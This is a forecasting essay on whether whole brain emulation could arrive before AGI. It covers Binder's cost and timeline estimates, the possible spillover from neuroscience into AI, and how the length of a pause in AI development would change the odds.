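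Learning the neurons' rules is probably the larger risk. Nobody has tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron, so the number of measurements needed is a guess. Binder puts the cost at about $100 million for a million measurements and $5–10 billion for a hundred million. Neurons in a dish may also behave differently from neurons in a brain, and checking how a model learns over several months means watching real animals for just as long. Small errors could matter a lot, since common drugs and minor genetic differences change how people think. Binder worries that an emulation with slightly wrong rules could be "effectively drunk or insane".

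AI could shorten this step by simulating the molecules in a synapse instead of growing cells. Simulation currently costs roughly $20,000 to $2 million per measurement, compared with $30 to $100 for a physical experiment. Better algorithms could close that cost gap, but Binder still expects researchers to need at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

A year therefore looks like a minimum, and several years seems more likely to me. Although the question is about AGI, Binder's answer also assumes a superintelligent AI, far beyond most definitions of AGI, that removes every obstacle except the physical ones. A system that only matched good human researchers would help much less.

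The estimate could be too long if such an AI invented a much faster way to scan. Binder doubts this, because any method has to extract about 2 petabytes of wiring data from details 15 nanometres across throughout the brain. But Binder admits not having tried very hard to imagine alternatives.

Binder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI would shorten the wait between AGI and emulation by only about 0.3 months, since later AI would redo most of the intellectual work.

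Someone would also have to want an emulation. Binder's central estimate is that running one would cost $8,000 to $40,000 per hour of human thought. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, and AI might cost far less. If AGI can already do the work, the reasons to spend billions on emulation would have to be curiosity, medicine or a wish to preserve particular people. Weak demand might explain part of the 43-year gap between the Metaculus medians for general AI (2030) and human emulation (2073), though the forecasters may not have considered how one affects the other.

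### Could brain research speed up AI instead?

Neuroscience could also help AI developers before it produces an emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers can't emulate a whole brain without first learning to emulate parts of it, and that AI companies could use those parts long before anyone finished the rest. For example, neuroscientists might work out how the cortex learns from moment to moment, but not how changes in gene activity affect it over hours. That wouldn't be enough for an emulation, but it might give AI companies a better learning algorithm. If modellers then used machine learning to fill the gaps, their model could become more capable without becoming more like a brain.

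Investors are already funding something similar. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, June 2026) describes a funding round more than three times the size of the five-year BRAIN CONNECTS programme. Flourish wants to find the brain's "core algorithm" and use it to build AI that learns continuously on much less power, according to *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, Slashdot's summary of a WIRED report. The company isn't trying to emulate a brain. If it succeeds, brain-inspired AI will look more likely to arrive before emulation, but so far the funding is evidence only of investors' hopes.

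Researchers from the MICrONS connectomics programme founded 12 companies, which raised $170 million, according to a former manager of the programme writing in The Transmitter (*Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*). This is good evidence that people and tools move from connectomics into industry, but it doesn't show that AI models improved as a result.

Binder thinks the effect on AI would be tiny, and estimates it as

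days gained = 365 × (neuroscience's share of AI progress) × (emulation funding ÷ yearly spending on relevant neuroscience)

Binder's central values are 3% for neuroscience's share of AI progress and 7% for the funding ratio, assuming $100 million of emulation funding. The result is 365 × 0.03 × 0.07, or about 0.8 days. The low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days.

The 3% is a judgement based partly on history. Of 20 major innovations in deep learning, Binder traces two directly to neuroscience: the idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used for images. Five have a weaker connection, and the other 13, including backpropagation and the transformer design behind language models, have none. Binder's best single guess for neuroscience's future contribution is zero, and the average is higher only because a large contribution is possible.

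The formula treats emulation funding as average neuroscience funding, and this is the part I trust least. If a $100 million project had a 1% chance of finding an insight that advanced AI by five years, the expected gain would be 18 days, over 20 times the central estimate. Binder does consider a sudden breakthrough, with a 20% chance per decade of an insight that advances AI by five years, but divides the expected gain across the whole field in proportion to spending. A project that studies how the brain learns could contribute much more than its proportional share, and one that only scans tissue could contribute much less.

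In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that an organisation aiming for a true human emulation would probably advance AI along the way, but he thinks connectomics alone would do little. In his view, the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which neuroscientists can study in small samples and have studied for years. They would learn more from a whole-brain connectome about the thousands of distinct groups of neurons behind innate drives such as hunger and loneliness, but AI companies don't need those drives to make a capable system.

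The essay is less certain that connectomics is harmless, but agrees that the argument mainly concerns projects that go all the way to emulation. The size of the spillover depends on whether researchers can copy a brain without understanding it, as in KatjaGrace's lock-picking analogy. If they have to understand it first, AI developers could use that understanding before anyone finishes an emulation.

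In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes expects that emulating a brain will require understanding it. He argues, among other things, that even the fastest computer can't simulate the individual transistors of Pong, a 1972 video game, in real time. The comparison seems weaker for brains, since a model neuron leaves out most of a cell's physics and, by Binder's hardware estimate, a human emulation could run in real time. The missing plasticity rules are a better reason to expect that researchers will have to understand the brain, at least in part.

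If AGI arrives around 2030, brain research has only a few years to contribute. Slower AI progress would give it more time, and would also make it more plausible that AI is missing an insight from neuroscience.

### If AI development paused

A long pause in AI development is the main way emulation could come first. The pause would have to last longer than the remaining work on emulation, and how much work remains depends on when the pause starts. If AI companies stopped now, emulation researchers would have to rely on today's tools. If the companies stopped just after building AGI and let researchers use it, emulation might need only a few more years.

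Binder models a pause that has the same chance of collapsing every month. In that case,

chance that the pause lasts T years = e^(−T ÷ average length)

The table applies this to three possible waits for a human emulation.

| Time emulation still needs | Pause lasting 1 year on average | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (Binder's estimate with AI's help) | 37% | 90% | 98% |
| 22 years (Schons's date) | Almost 0% | 11% | 64% |
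| 42 years (human connectome at the pace since 2020) | Almost 0% | 1.5% | 43% |

These are the chances that the pause lasts long enough, and emulation could still fail for other reasons. The chances in the lower two rows may also be too high, because a strict pause could stop researchers from improving the software that traces neurons. A pause limited to general-purpose models would probably interfere less with that work.

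People disagree about whether a long pause is achievable. Binder gives a 10% chance that politics would permit one even in a world where emulations were useful for safety. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay AI considerably. Byrnes considers this extremely unlikely, and warns that researchers working on alternatives to language models could present their own work as the safe option. A pause aimed only at language models might therefore send money to brain-inspired AI, which could still arrive before emulation.

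A pause in AI development could delay emulation while making it more likely to arrive before AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives human emulation a 40% chance by 2050 if AI keeps improving and 10% if a long pause begins soon. If the forecaster raises the chance of such a pause from 10% to 50%, the overall probability of emulation by 2050 falls from 37% to 25%, even though emulation is now more likely to come before AGI.

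Forecasters should make separate projections, with and without a pause in AI development, for the indicators that depend most on software: proofreading hours per neuron, the size of the largest connectome, and scores for predicting neural activity. They should do the same for the price of computing, because spending by AI companies funds much of the development of the chips an emulation would run on. A pause should have less effect on the number of suitable microscopes, the volume of tissue laboratories can prepare each week, and the time needed to test learning in animals.
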